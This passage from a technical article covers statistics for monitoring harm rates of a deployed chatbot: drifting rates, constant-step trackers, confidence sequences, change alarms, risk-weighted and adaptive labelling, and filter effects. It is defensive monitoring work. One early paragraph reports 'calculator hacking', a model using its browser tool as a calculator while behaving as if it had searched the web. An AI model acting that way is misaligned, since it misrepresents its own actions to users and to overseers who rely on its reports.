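Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, mainly to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They randomly sampled conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A judge labelled these replies and, after the release, the new model's replies to actual users.

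They also compared weekly rates within the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leaving out GPT-5.4 because its sample covered only two weeks. The median variation across categories was larger within a deployment than between one deployment and the next. Above the 75th percentile, variation was larger between deployments. For example, hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 turns between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

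Williams and colleagues warn that updates to the system prompt and other adjustments confound the weekly comparison. This makes it harder to tell why the rates moved, but it matters less for a confidence interval, since an edited system prompt violates the assumption of a single distribution just as new traffic does. Sampling error is a more serious problem. The GPT-5 sample had about 200,000 conversations from 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week if they were spread evenly. At 7.7 cases of graphic violence per 100,000 turns, that is about one case a week, and chance alone would make the weekly rate jump several-fold. The comparison is good evidence that rates move within a deployment, but the true changes are probably smaller than the measured ones.

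The forecasts show that a rate can differ greatly from a careful estimate. "Calculator hacking" is when a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the realised rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 11.0. If the forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, it is based on about three events, and the exact 95% interval has an upper limit of 4.4 per 100,000.

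Changing traffic explains little of that error. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own production conversations, which separates the effect of different requests from the effect of an unrealistic test environment. Most of the large errors came from the environment. If the test environment had been perfectly realistic, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, still far more than the ±6% sampling error of a rate based on 1,000 events.

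### Three targets

Let p_k be the chance that response k is harmful. The average rate since launch is p̄ = (p_1 + … + p_n)/n, and the current rate is p_n. The long-run rate is the level around which the p_k fluctuate, which would show up in an average over a period much longer than the log. The three rates are equal when the stream is stationary and the labels are independent.

In the earlier example, the harm rate is 0.05% for the first 500,000 responses and 0.15% for the rest. The usual interval, 0.094% to 0.106%, contains the average rate since launch but neither of the two actual rates. A log with a single change gives almost no information about the long-run rate, and if the change came from a new model, there may be no long-run rate.

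Estimators that agree when rates are stable can also give different results when rates change. Suppose that 2% of requests in the first half are not benign and draw harmful responses 1% of the time, while in the second half 8% are not benign and draw them 3% of the time. Two counters give 1,300 harmful responses to 50,000 such requests, or 2.6%. The recursion for the same rate, with steps of 1/(2√k), follows the rate from 1% to 3%. The average of its estimates is about 2%, because it weights the two halves by all requests instead of by those that are not benign. Both figures are correct, but a developer should know which one the dashboard shows.

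### Why the usual variance is safe for the average

Suppose that the labels are independent and the p_k are fixed numbers, whatever their pattern. The count of harmful responses has a variance equal to the sum of p_k(1 − p_k), which is the sum of the p_k minus the sum of their squares. The first sum is np̄. The second is np̄² plus the sum of (p_k − p̄)². Therefore

variance of the count = np̄(1 − p̄) − the sum of (p_k − p̄)²

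The usual formula keeps only the first term. The second term can only reduce the variance, so for large n the usual interval covers the average rate since launch at least as often as its stated confidence level. The same is true of the multiplier bootstrap for a plain rate, because the bootstrap variance is also about np̂(1 − p̂).

For rare harms, the difference is tiny. In the example, the formula gives a variance of 999, and the true variance is 998.75. If a refusal rate rises from 10% to 50% halfway through, the interval is 11% too wide and its coverage is about 97%.

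### Why it is too small for a long-run rate

Suppose that the rate fluctuates randomly from day to day, with a mean of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, and that the developer wants to estimate the mean. At a million responses a month, the expected number of harmful responses per day averages about 33, with a standard deviation of 10. Over 30 independent days, these fluctuations add 30 × 10² = 3,000 to the variance of the count, on top of the 1,000 from ordinary sampling. The correct interval is 1,000 ± 124. The usual interval is 1,000 ± 62, which has a coverage of about 67%.

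Even with unlimited labels per day, 30 days of such fluctuations leave an uncertainty of ±11% in the long-run rate. An interval computed from the 30 daily counts, as suggested for dependent responses, has the right width here only because the days are independent. If the rate drifts over weeks, a month contains perhaps four independent values, and an interval computed from daily counts is too narrow.

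The right variance is thus 1,000 for a report on this particular month and 4,000 for a prediction about other months.

### Tracking the rate now

To follow the current rate, an estimate has to forget old responses. The simplest way is to stop shrinking the steps:

θ_k = θ_(k−1) + α(X_k − θ_(k−1))

Expanding this rule gives the label from j responses ago the weight α(1 − α)^j. The weighted average age of the labels is (1 − α)/α, or about 1/α, so if the rate rises by v per response, the estimate is too low by about v/α on average. If each label has variance σ², the variance of the estimate is α²σ² Σ_j (1 − α)^(2j) = ασ²/(2 − α), or about ασ²/2.

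A larger step reduces the lag and increases the noise. The mean squared error is

v²/α² + ασ²/2

Setting its derivative to zero gives −2v²/α³ + σ²/2 = 0, so the best step is

α = (4v²/σ²)^(1/3)

Suppose the harm rate climbs steadily from 0.05% to 0.15% over a million responses, instead of jumping. Then v = 10⁻⁹, σ² is about 0.001, and the best α is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. The shrinking steps 1/(2√k) would reach this size only after a billion responses.

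A moving window estimates the rate as the plain proportion over the last w responses. Its lag is about vw/2 and its variance is σ²/w, so a window of w = 2/α has nearly the same lag and variance as a constant step α. The table gives the lag and errors for the steady climb, in percentage points.

| Step α | Equivalent window | Lag | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error | Coverage if the interval ignores the lag |
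|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 252,000 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 48% |
| 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 126,000 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 89% |
| 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 63,000 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 94% |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 31,500 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 95% |

At the best step, the lag is always 0.71 standard deviations, whatever v and σ² are, so an interval that doesn't account for it has only 89% coverage. Doubling the step restores most of the lost coverage but makes the interval about 40% wider. Since v is unknown in practice, a step that is too large is safer than one that is too small.

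Changes in the rate of a rare harm are hard to track because the best window contains few harmful responses. If a rate changes by an amount equal to its average while np harmful responses arrive, the best window contains about 1.26(np)^(2/3) of them. In the example, that is 126 responses, and the typical error is 11% of the rate. For a harm a hundred times rarer, it is about six responses, and the typical error is 51% of the rate.

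After a sudden jump in the rate, a window contains no old labels once w new responses have arrived, while an estimate with a constant step of 2/w still has 14% of the gap to close. The window also has a clearer target, the average over the last w responses, for which the developer can compute an exact interval from two counts. This requires keeping the last w labels or a list of hourly counts. In the original example with the jump halfway, a constant step of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ gives an interval of about 0.129% to 0.171% at the end of the log, which contains the current rate.

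### Constant steps in regression

For logistic regression and other nonlinear problems, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analyse constant-step estimates as a time series. They prove that two runs on the same data from different starting guesses approach each other at a geometric rate if the loss is strongly convex and the step α is below an explicit limit. The estimate keeps fluctuating, by an amount proportional to √α, around a centre that differs slightly from the target.

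That difference equals αΔ₁ + α²Δ₂ plus a remainder of order α^(5/2), where the vectors Δ₁ and Δ₂ do not depend on the step. Combining the averages from three runs, with steps of α, 2α and 4α, can therefore cancel the first two terms. The combination is 8/3 of the first average, minus twice the second, plus 1/3 of the third. The plain harm rate does not need this correction because its recursion is linear.

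The paper also proves a central limit theorem for the averages and gives an online estimate of their long-run variance. But in simulations with 500 runs per setting, the nominal 95% intervals needed a lot of data to approach 95% coverage. For linear regression, coverage was 19% to 29% after 5,000 observations and 90% to 95% after 100,000. For logistic regression, it was 17% to 25% after 50,000 observations and 89% to 92% after a million, even though about half the outcomes were positive and a small penalty made the loss strongly convex.

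All of this assumes i.i.d. data. The theory describes how a constant-step estimate behaves while the rate is stable, which is a useful baseline, but it gives no confidence interval for a coefficient that drifts. A developer who changes the system prompt every few weeks may never collect a million labels under stable conditions.

### Confidence sequences for the average so far

Some confidence sequences allow changing rates without modification. For each response, Howard and colleagues consider the chance of harm given everything before it, and their target is the average of these chances so far. This target may change with every response, and the labels need not be independent. Their formula for bounded scores gave 1,000 ± 150 for a constant rate, and it gives practically the same interval, 0.085% to 0.115%, when the rate jumps halfway through. The formula is valid for the average since launch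 at every reading, but this interval, like the fixed-time one, excludes the current rate.

The betting sequences do not allow the rate to change, because then no single candidate rate makes the game fair. In a simulation in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, the chance of a positive label fell abruptly from 80% to 20%. That paper's sequence and the one by Howard and colleagues followed the running average, but a closed-form sequence that assumes a constant mean did not.

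The new sequence was also narrower in those simulations, but this advantage does not hold for rare harms. Its width depends on the sum of −ln(1 − x) − x over all labels, where x is the distance between a label and its forecast. For a harmful response with a forecast of 0.1%, this term is about 5.9, whereas the x²/2 it replaces is about 0.5. In the example, the interval would be about 1,000 ± 400.

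Waudby-Smith and colleagues extend their asymptotic sequence in the same way. The multiplier is the c_n given earlier, except that u now grows with the estimated total variance instead of the number of responses. The theorem requires that the total variance grows without limit, extreme values are not too common, and the variance estimate is consistent. With comparable tuning, the interval is again about 1,000 ± 103.

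In this example, the intersection of the intervals becomes empty. After 500,000 responses, the confidence sequence by Howard and colleagues gives 0.033% to 0.067%, which doesn't overlap the final interval of 0.085% to 0.115%. Each interval still contains the rate it estimates. If the rate were constant, the chance of the intersection ever becoming empty would be at most 5%, so an empty intersection can serve as an alarm that the rate has changed.

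### Detecting a change

An empty intersection is a slow signal that the rate has changed. In the example, the intersection becomes empty about 245,000 responses after the jump, or about a week at a million responses a month, because half a million earlier responses dilute the new ones.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes the usual measures for comparing alarms. The average run length is the expected number of responses before a false alarm when nothing changes. The detection delay is the expected number of responses between a change and the alarm, given that no alarm came before the change. The paper also notes that some methods instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which often lengthens the delay. The empty intersection is one of these methods.

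Betting can give a much faster alarm if the developer knows the normal rate, say 0.05%, and wants to detect a rise to 0.15%. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by 3 after a harmful response and by about 0.999 after a harmless one, which makes the game fair at the normal rate. But a bettor who starts at launch has only about e^(−226) of the original stake left when the rate jumps, and would need about 350,000 more responses to reach 20 times the original stake.

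Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, avoid this by starting a new bettor at every response and adding up the wealth of all of them. The developer has to store only the total:

M_k = (M_(k−1) + 1) × L_k

where L_k is 3 or 0.999. Before a change, each new bettor brings 1 and can expect no gain, so the average total when the alarm sounds is at most the average number of responses until then. If the alarm sounds once M reaches 12 million, the average run length must therefore be at least 12 million responses, or a year of traffic. By a rough calculation, the delay after the jump is only about 13,000 responses, less than half a day.

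This guarantee depends on assuming the correct normal rate. If the true rate is 0.06%, false alarms become roughly ten times as frequent, and a baseline of 100,000 responses is too small to reliably distinguish that rate from the assumed one. The developer can use the upper confidence limit from the baseline period as the normal rate, which makes false alarms less likely but detection slower. Dependence between responses is also a problem, because one user who gets fifteen harmful responses in quick succession sets off the alarm alone (3¹⁵ is over 14 million). Counting at most one harmful response per user per day would prevent this.

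A stable baseline may not exist. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested alarms within single dialogues, where quality began to decline at the first turn, before a reference period could be established. In a version without this background decline, rules tuned on GPT-4o-mini failed on two other models. A cumulative-sum rule, a classical method related to the betting alarm, detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues in one model and 1 of 18 in the other. These dialogues lasted only a few dozen turns, so the detection rates are weak evidence about a stream of a million responses, but they are a reason to test an alarm again on each new model.

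A developer who doesn't know the baseline rate can look for a change by comparing earlier responses with later ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) builds one confidence sequence forwards from the first response and another backwards from the latest, and raises an alarm when the two do not overlap. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) starts a new sequence at every response and raises an alarm when the intervals no longer share a common value. If each sequence has error probability δ, the average number of responses before a false alarm is at least 1/δ. At 12 million responses a year, limiting false alarms to about one a year requires δ = 1/12,000,000, which makes each interval roughly twice as wide as with δ = 0.05.

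A separate alarm for each category is worth the added delay. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found a change that a single overall score would have missed, because it affected only some kinds of behaviour. Twenty betting alarms produce twenty times as many false alarms as one unless the threshold is twenty times higher. In the example, the higher threshold adds only about 4,600 responses to the delay.

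### Restarting after an update

A developer who knows when the model or system prompt changed doesn't need to detect the change and can start new counts from that date. A constant-step estimate should restart with steps of 1/j, where j is the number of responses since the update, and switch to the constant step α once 1/j falls to α. Until then, the estimate equals the plain proportion since the update. The first intervals will be wide, and for rare harms they should be exact intervals.

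Comparing rates before and after the update requires enough events in both periods. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* discusses whether a rise from 0.4% to 0.9% is real. With 1,000 responses in each period, the rise is from 4 events to 9, which could easily happen by chance. Chance would almost never produce the same rise with 10,000 responses in each period, where the counts are 40 and 90. Small counts also make it hard to rule out a change. If there are 4 events in 1,000 responses both before and after, the 95% interval for the difference still includes a rise of about 0.55 percentage points, which is more than the original rate.

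Companies that use someone else's model may not know when it changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) queried 53 API endpoints daily for 23 days and found persistent changes in the outputs of eight. These companies need a way to detect changes as well as a record of known release dates. Developers need both too, because new jailbreaks can appear without notice.

Xie recommends suspending the old guarantees after an alarm and rebuilding them for the new conditions. The new estimate should use only responses that arrive after the alarm, because alarms tend to sound when harmful responses happen to be unusually frequent. Each restarted confidence sequence has its own chance of missing the true rate. A developer who expects up to twelve restarts a year and wants 95% coverage for all the sequences together, including the first, can set δ = 0.05/13 for each, which makes the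 intervals about a quarter wider.

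## Samples chosen by risk scores or by earlier results

At a harm rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 responses contains about ten harmful ones. To find more, a developer can use a classifier to flag suspicious responses and label those more often. Suppose the classifier flags 1% of a month's million responses. If 8% of the flagged responses and 0.02% of the rest are harmful, the overall rate is 0.01 × 8% + 0.99 × 0.02%, or about 0.1%. The developer labels 5,000 responses from each group and finds about 401 harmful ones, 400 of them flagged. The raw share of harmful responses in the sample is about 4%, forty times the true rate. The multiplier bootstrap on this raw share would put a narrow interval around 4%.

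### Weighting each label by its inclusion probability

Since the developer chose the imbalance, the developer can also undo it. Let π_k be the inclusion probability of response k, and let I_k be 1 if the developer labels it and 0 if not. With N responses in total, the weighted estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) × the sum of I_kX_k/π_k

For a given response, I_k equals 1 with probability π_k, so I_kX_k/π_k equals X_k on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any set of positive inclusion probabilities. This method is called inverse-probability weighting. If a response with a 1 in 198 chance of selection is selected, it counts as 198 responses.

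| Group | Responses | Labels | Inclusion probability | Weight | Harmful labels expected | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 2 | 400 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 5,000 | 0.505% | 198 | 1 | 198 |

The weighted counts add up to 998 in a million, which is the true rate. The method works only if the developer knows every π_k and none of them is zero. It doesn't work for user reports, because nobody knows how likely a user is to report a given response.

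The square of I_kX_k/π_k is I_kX_k/π_k², which averages X_k/π_k, so for i.i.d. responses the variance of the estimate is

(E[X/π] − p²)/N

Here E[X/π] is 0.0008 × 2 + 0.000198 × 198 = 0.0408, and the standard error is 0.020 percentage points. Uniform sampling with the same 10,000 labels has π = 0.01 throughout and a standard error of 0.032 points. Uniform sampling would require about 24,500 labels to match the weighted sample's standard error.

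The even split gives the flagged group too many labels. For a fixed number of labels, E[X/π] is smallest when π is proportional to the square root of the risk. A flagged response is 400 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one, so it should be 20 times as likely to get a label, but the even split makes it 99 times as likely. The best split gives about 1,700 labels to the flagged group and lowers the standard error to 0.017 points. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) also uses the model's predictions for unlabelled items. Its method concentrates labels where the model is uncertain and relies on the model's predictions where the model is confident.

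The even split has a smaller standard error than uniform sampling but worse coverage. Its nominal 95% interval covers the true rate about 63% of the time, compared with about 93% under uniform sampling, where the expected number of harmful labels is ten. In the even split, 96% of the variance comes from the unflagged group, in which the developer expects only one harmful label. With probability 37% there is none, and then the estimate is about 0.08% and the normal interval runs from 0.072% to 0.088%, which excludes the true rate.

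A safer method is to compute an exact 97.5% interval for each group and add the limits. With 400 flagged events and one unflagged event, this gives 0.07% to 0.21%. For ten events in a uniform sample, the exact 95% interval is 0.05% to 0.18%, so the risk scores have improved only the lower limit. Labels on flagged responses can establish a minimum rate of harm, but ruling out a large amount of harm that the classifier misses requires many labels on unflagged responses.

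### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest has run a system of this kind every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe it. Their target is the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy. Item j has C_j views and a risk score s_j from the platform's safety models, and its sampling weight is

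w_j = C_j^ν × (s_j^γ + ε)

In production both exponents are 1, so the weight is roughly views times risk. The small constant ε is a floor that keeps even items with a score of zero selectable. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median score. For a chatbot, C_j would be 1 because each response usually has one reader.

For each item, the system draws a random number U between 0 and 1, computes −ln(U)/w_j, and keeps the items with the m smallest results, where m is the day's label budget. It never has to hold more than m items in memory, so it can sample from a stream. A language model then labels the sample. The Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator divides the sum of C_jY_j/p_j over the sample by the sum of C_j/p_j, where p_j is an item's probability of selection in a single draw and Y_j is its label. Because it also estimates the total number of views from the sample, the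 same sample can give rates for a country or a part of the site without a new draw.

Using risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest does not disclose the absolute rates, so the evidence on precision comes from a simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating, and 10,000 labels. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

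To catch this, the dashboards show Kish's effective sample size, (Σa_i)²/Σa_i², where a_i is the weight of sampled item i in the estimate. It equals the number of labels when all weights are the same. In the simulation it fell to 8% of the number of labels at γ = 2 and 1% at γ = 4. It helps detect uneven weights but measures precision poorly. In the example with the even split, it is about 5,100, which suggests a standard error of 0.044 points. The true standard error is 0.020 points, because most of the harmful responses have the small weight of 2.

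Dobi and colleagues also made the simulated risk scores less accurate. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the rate, but the interval widened by 27% under moderate deterioration and 63% under severe. The effective sample size hardly changed, so they also monitor the number of violations found.

Any floor ε above zero removes the bias, but in the simulation ε was one millionth, so one violation with a score near zero would count for a very large number of views. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) uses a stronger floor. It mixes the risk-based probabilities with uniform ones, giving the uniform part a share of 1 − τ, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − τ) times the uniform weight. With τ = 1/2, a response that looks perfectly safe has at least half the chance of being labelled that it would have in a uniform sample.

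### Importance sampling for a single prompt

Reweighting also helps before release, when the developer can choose how to generate the responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful output to a particular prompt. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and count each harmful output y P(y)/Q(y) times, where P(y) is the original model's probability of giving y and Q(y) is the unsafe model's. Each harmful output then contributes Q(y) × P(y)/Q(y) = P(y) per sample on average, so the estimate is correct on average for the original model.

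The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would contain no harmful output 95% of the time. The unsafe version must be able to produce every kind of harmful output that the original can. If it produces one kind much more rarely than the original does, that kind either never appears in the sample or gets a huge weight when it does. Each estimate also applies to only one prompt, so a harm rate for deployment would still require a representative sample of prompts.

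### When earlier labels decide what to label next

A developer may want to label more responses on topics where harm has recently turned up. The inclusion probability π_k then depends on the labels so far. Suppose the responses are still i.i.d. and the developer fixes π_k before seeing label k. The weighted error I_kX_k/π_k − p then has mean zero given the past, so the running sum of these errors is a martingale and the estimate remains unbiased. The errors are also uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, as it would be if they were independent.

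The estimate's normality is less robust. Suppose that two topics each have 100,000 responses a week and a harm rate of 0.1%. In the first week, the developer labels 10% of each topic's responses, which include an average of ten harmful ones per topic. In the second week, the developer labels 18% of the responses in the topic where it found more harmful ones and 2% in the other. The table shows a topic's estimate by its first-week result.

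| First-week result | Labels over both weeks | Raw share, on average | Weighted estimate, on average | Standard error of weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful labels | 28,000 | 0.106% | 0.109% | 0.020 points |
| Fewer harmful labels | 12,000 | 0.085% | 0.091% | 0.039 points |

Labelling where harm was last seen makes topics look safer than they are. The raw shares average 0.096%, below the true rate of 0.1%, because a topic whose count is high by chance gets many more labels that correct it, while a topic whose count is low by chance gets few. The weighted estimates average exactly 0.1%, but they come from a mixture of two distributions, one twice as wide as the other. More traffic narrows both distributions but leaves the ratio of their widths unchanged, so the mixture never becomes normal.

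Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, simulated the same design a million times with two equally good treatments and normally distributed outcomes. They found the same downward bias in the simple mean and a heavy-tailed distribution for the weighted mean. The interval is only slightly affected in this mild case. When each error is divided by its own standard error, two-sided coverage is still 95% in the limit, but the interval misses the true value by being too high in 3% of samples and too low in 2%, instead of 2.5% each.

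The martingale central limit theorem, which extends the ordinary central limit theorem to such sums, has two main conditions. The variances of the terms given the past must add up to nearly the same total in every run, and no single term may contribute a noticeable part of the sum. The two-topic example violates the first condition. The second can fail when inclusion probabilities approach zero, because the weights 1/π_k then grow without limit.

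*Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) shows when the first condition fails for common bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among several options, called arms, and favour those that have done well. The selection probabilities converge if one arm is best. If two arms tie for best, the algorithm favours one of them by chance, and the ordinary difference between the two sample means is not normal even in the limit. Exact ties are rare, but Zhang and colleagues show that for any batch size there is a small nonzero difference for which the normal approximation is still poor. In their simulations with 25 batches, normal intervals had less than 95% coverage when the difference between the arms was small relative to the noise. A monitoring team choosing among topics with similar harm rates would have the same problem.

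Hadad and colleagues tested stronger adaptivity, with three arms, up to 100,000 observations and selection probabilities as low as t^(−0.7)/3 at step t. Normal intervals around the simple means showed "severe under-coverage" when the arms differed little or not at all. Adaptive selection may also fail to reduce the number of labels needed. The method in Wu's *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) uses the labels collected so far to choose each item to label. Wu reports near-nominal coverage on eight data sets, but in comparisons with simpler methods, including uniform sampling, the extra adaptivity sometimes reduced precision.

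### Stabilising the variance

In the two-topic example, the trouble comes from adding two weekly errors whose relative sizes depend on the first week's result. The repair by Hadad and colleagues is to weight the weekly estimates so that each contributes the same variance. The standard error of a weekly estimate is proportional to 1/√π, so the weight is √π. For the topic with fewer harmful labels, the weights are √0.10 = 0.316 and √0.02 = 0.141:

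combined estimate = (0.316 × week 1 + 0.141 × week 2)/(0.316 + 0.141)

The error divided by its standard error is now (z₁ + z₂)/√2, where z₁ and z₂ are the standardized errors of the two weeks. In a large sample, z₂ has a standard normal distribution whatever happened in week 1, so the combination is normal too. The standard error for this topic also falls, from 0.039 to 0.031 points. The change also biases the estimate slightly, by about 2% of the rate here, although the standardized error is centred at zero.

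In the general version, observation t in a stream of planned length T gets the weight √(π_t/T). Hadad and colleagues prefer a refinement that gives even less weight to observations with very small π_t. In their simulations, intervals built with either set of weights had roughly correct coverage. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) stabilises the variance instead by comparing each policy with a randomised baseline.

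Zhang and colleagues keep the selection probabilities fixed within each batch, standardize the difference between two arms in that batch, and average the standardized differences. Their method also works when the rates of both arms rise and fall together between batches, whereas the method of Hadad and colleagues is not guaranteed to. Zhang's method controlled false positives better with up to about 300 observations. From 500 onwards, Hadad's method also controlled them and had slightly more power when rates were stable. A monitoring team could treat each day as a batch and change the selection probabilities only at midnight.

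These results are less useful for rare harms. Hadad and colleagues found the normal approximation adequate for an arm with only about 50 observations, but at a harm rate of 0.1%, 50 responses would include 0.05 harmful ones on average. Their theorem allows inclusion probabilities to fall like t^(−α) for any α below 1. A floor of t^(−0.7) meets this condition but would guarantee only about 200 labels in a million responses, too few for the developer to learn much about a rare harm.

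The betting confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas do not use the normal approximation. They apply to weighted labels if the harm rate is constant and the developer scales the labels to between 0 and 1 by dividing them by the largest possible weight, such as 198. The interval is valid at every reading under any adaptive sampling rule with a fixed minimum probability, but it will be wide when a few harmful labels carry most of the weight. The methods of Hadad and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues require the length of data collection to be fixed in advance.

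### Weights in the recursion and the bootstrap

For linear stochastic approximation, the developer multiplies each correction by I_k/π_k:

θ_k = θ_(k−1) − α_k(I_k/π_k)(A_kθ_(k−1) − b_k)

Since I_k/π_k is 1 on average for every response, the average correction and its root θ* are the same as if the developer had labelled everything. Unlabelled responses leave the estimate alone. The weight also lengthens the step, however. With α_k = 1/(2√k) and a weight of 198, the plain-rate recursion overshoots the new label until about response 9,800, so the step size needs a large offset k₀. For a plain rate, the developer can avoid this by weighting only the label:

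θ_k = θ_(k−1) − α_k(θ_(k−1) − I_kX_k/π_k)

This version lowers the estimate slightly after every unlabelled response, and its average is close to the weighted estimate p̂.

Each bootstrap replicate multiplies the correction by a random weight w_k as well as by I_k/π_k. All replicates use the same selections I_k, because these are part of the data. In the example with the even split, the bootstrap variance of the weighted count is 400 × 2² + 1 × 198² = 40,804. This gives a standard error of 202 in a million, or 0.020 percentage points, which is correct. But almost all of the variance comes from one response. If the developer had not found that response, the bootstrap standard error would have been 0.004 points.

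If π_k depends only on the response, the selections and labels are still i.i.d., so the theorems for averaged estimates still apply. Their constants get worse because the noise can be as large as 198 instead of 1. The classical Berry–Esseen bound, with the general constant of 0.469, is 0.44 for the weighted estimate and 0.15 for a uniform sample with the same number of labels. Risk-based selection reduces the error in the estimate but makes that error less normal.

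If π_k depends on earlier labels, several steps of the i.i.d. proofs fail. The inequality by Shao and Zhang requires the main part of the error to be a sum of independent terms, which it no longer is. The sharper proof by Butyrin and colleagues relies on the influence of each observation fading, but one early label can now redirect thousands of later ones. Their argument for the bootstrap covariance fails for the same reason. In the two-topic example, one extra harmful label in a near-tie changes a topic's standard error from 0.020 to 0.039 points.

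The bootstrap replicates still measure the variance that a particular run produced, because their random weights are independent of the selections. This does not prove that the actual error is normal with that variance. If the inclusion probabilities converge to the same values in every run, a martingale central limit theorem can prove normality in the limit, but it does not give the n^(−1/2) convergence rate of the i.i.d. case.

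### Gradient descent on adaptively collected data

Shen, Zhang and Zhou (2026) prove such limit results for linear regression in *SGD with Dependent Data*. Their setting fits a developer who tries several system prompts at once, sends each request to the prompt that currently looks safest for it, and sees only that prompt's outcome. With some probability, the algorithm explores by picking a prompt at random instead. Each prompt has its own coefficients, and each response updates only the coefficients of the prompt that produced it. Each prompt's linear model holds for every kind of request, so choosing prompts by the request's features does not bias the coefficients, and inverse-probability weights are unnecessary.

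The results concern the last estimate, not the Polyak–Ruppert average, and assume step sizes that shrink like 1/t. If the exploration probability stays above a positive constant, then with high probability the squared error for d coefficients is at most of order (d + log t)/t for every prompt, at all times simultaneously. If the exploration probability falls to zero, this bound holds only for prompts that are the best choice for a substantial part of the traffic. For other prompts, the error bound stops shrinking because the algorithm hardly ever uses them.

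The last estimate is also asymptotically normal, with a remainder of order 1/t, which is negligible compared with the standard error of order 1/√t. This requires, among other things, that:

- the exploration probability converges;
- the variances of the features and of the noise, given the past, converge too;
- few requests lie close to the boundary where two prompts are equally good;
- the features have mean zero given the past;
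- the noise is independent of the features given the past.

The last two conditions rule out the most obvious uses for safety rates. A plain rate is a regression on the constant 1, which does not have mean zero, and the variance of a yes-or-no harm label changes with the features whenever they predict harm. The step size must also exceed a multiple of 1/(λt), where λ is a lower bound on the curvature, so the developer needs to know roughly how small the curvature can be.

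In simulations with 99 coefficients, five arms and about a million steps, the estimation error for the best arm was almost the same whether the exploration probability stayed constant or fell like 1/√t or 1/t. Shen and colleagues did not measure coverage in these runs, and their limit theorem does not bound the coverage error at a given sample size. The work makes it plausible that gradient descent works with adaptive data, but a developer cannot yet use it to build a confidence interval for a harm rate.

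### When monitoring changes the traffic

Inverse-probability weights correct for how responses are chosen for labeling, but not for changes a developer makes because of the labels, such as adding a filter after seeing a cluster of harmful responses. The later harm rate then depends on the earlier labels and their chance errors, whereas drift from outside causes does not. The martingale argument still holds for the average harm rate since launch, which the confidence sequences of Howard and colleagues cover, but this average now describes the model together with the developer's reactions to it.

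Before-and-after comparisons are particularly misleading. Suppose a developer tracks 20 categories of harm, each with ten expected events a month, and adds a filter for whichever category has the highest count. That count will average about 16, and the same category's count the next month will average ten even if the filter does nothing, an apparent improvement of almost 40%. To avoid this, the developer can split the labels at random, using one half to choose the category and the other to measure the baseline. Switching on the filter for a random half of users is better still, because it also removes the effect of outside changes in traffic.

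Users react as well. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests would each draw a harmful response, and a new filter refuses 80% of such requests. If nobody tried again, 200 harmful responses would remain. But suppose that after each refusal the user rephrases the request with probability 75%, and the filter again stops 80% of attempts. The expected number of harmful responses per original request, h, then satisfies

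h = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 × h

so h = 0.5 and 500 harmful responses remain. The filter stops 80% of attempts but halves the harm rate. The refusals number about 2,000, twice the number of original requests, because the same people appear repeatedly. Counting the share of users or conversations with at least one harmful response avoids this double counting, and it also deals with the dependence between attempts.

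Filters can also undermine the sampling design. If the developer blocks everything that the classifier flags, the remaining harm rate is about 0.02%, all of it in the unflagged group, where one harmful response was expected among 5,000 labels. The old split would use half of the labels on responses that no longer reach anyone. The developer should move those labels to the remaining traffic. When the classifier changes, the developer should also compare estimates based on the old and new scores, and the two estimates should agree within sampling error. Pinterest makes this comparison whenever it updates its scoring model.

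Pinterest also separates measurement from enforcement. Labels in the daily sample trigger no action against content or users, so they cannot directly change the rate they help to measure. They still have some indirect influence, because experts review violating items that recur with many views, and new threats found in this review feed into enforcement.

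## Errors made by automated judges

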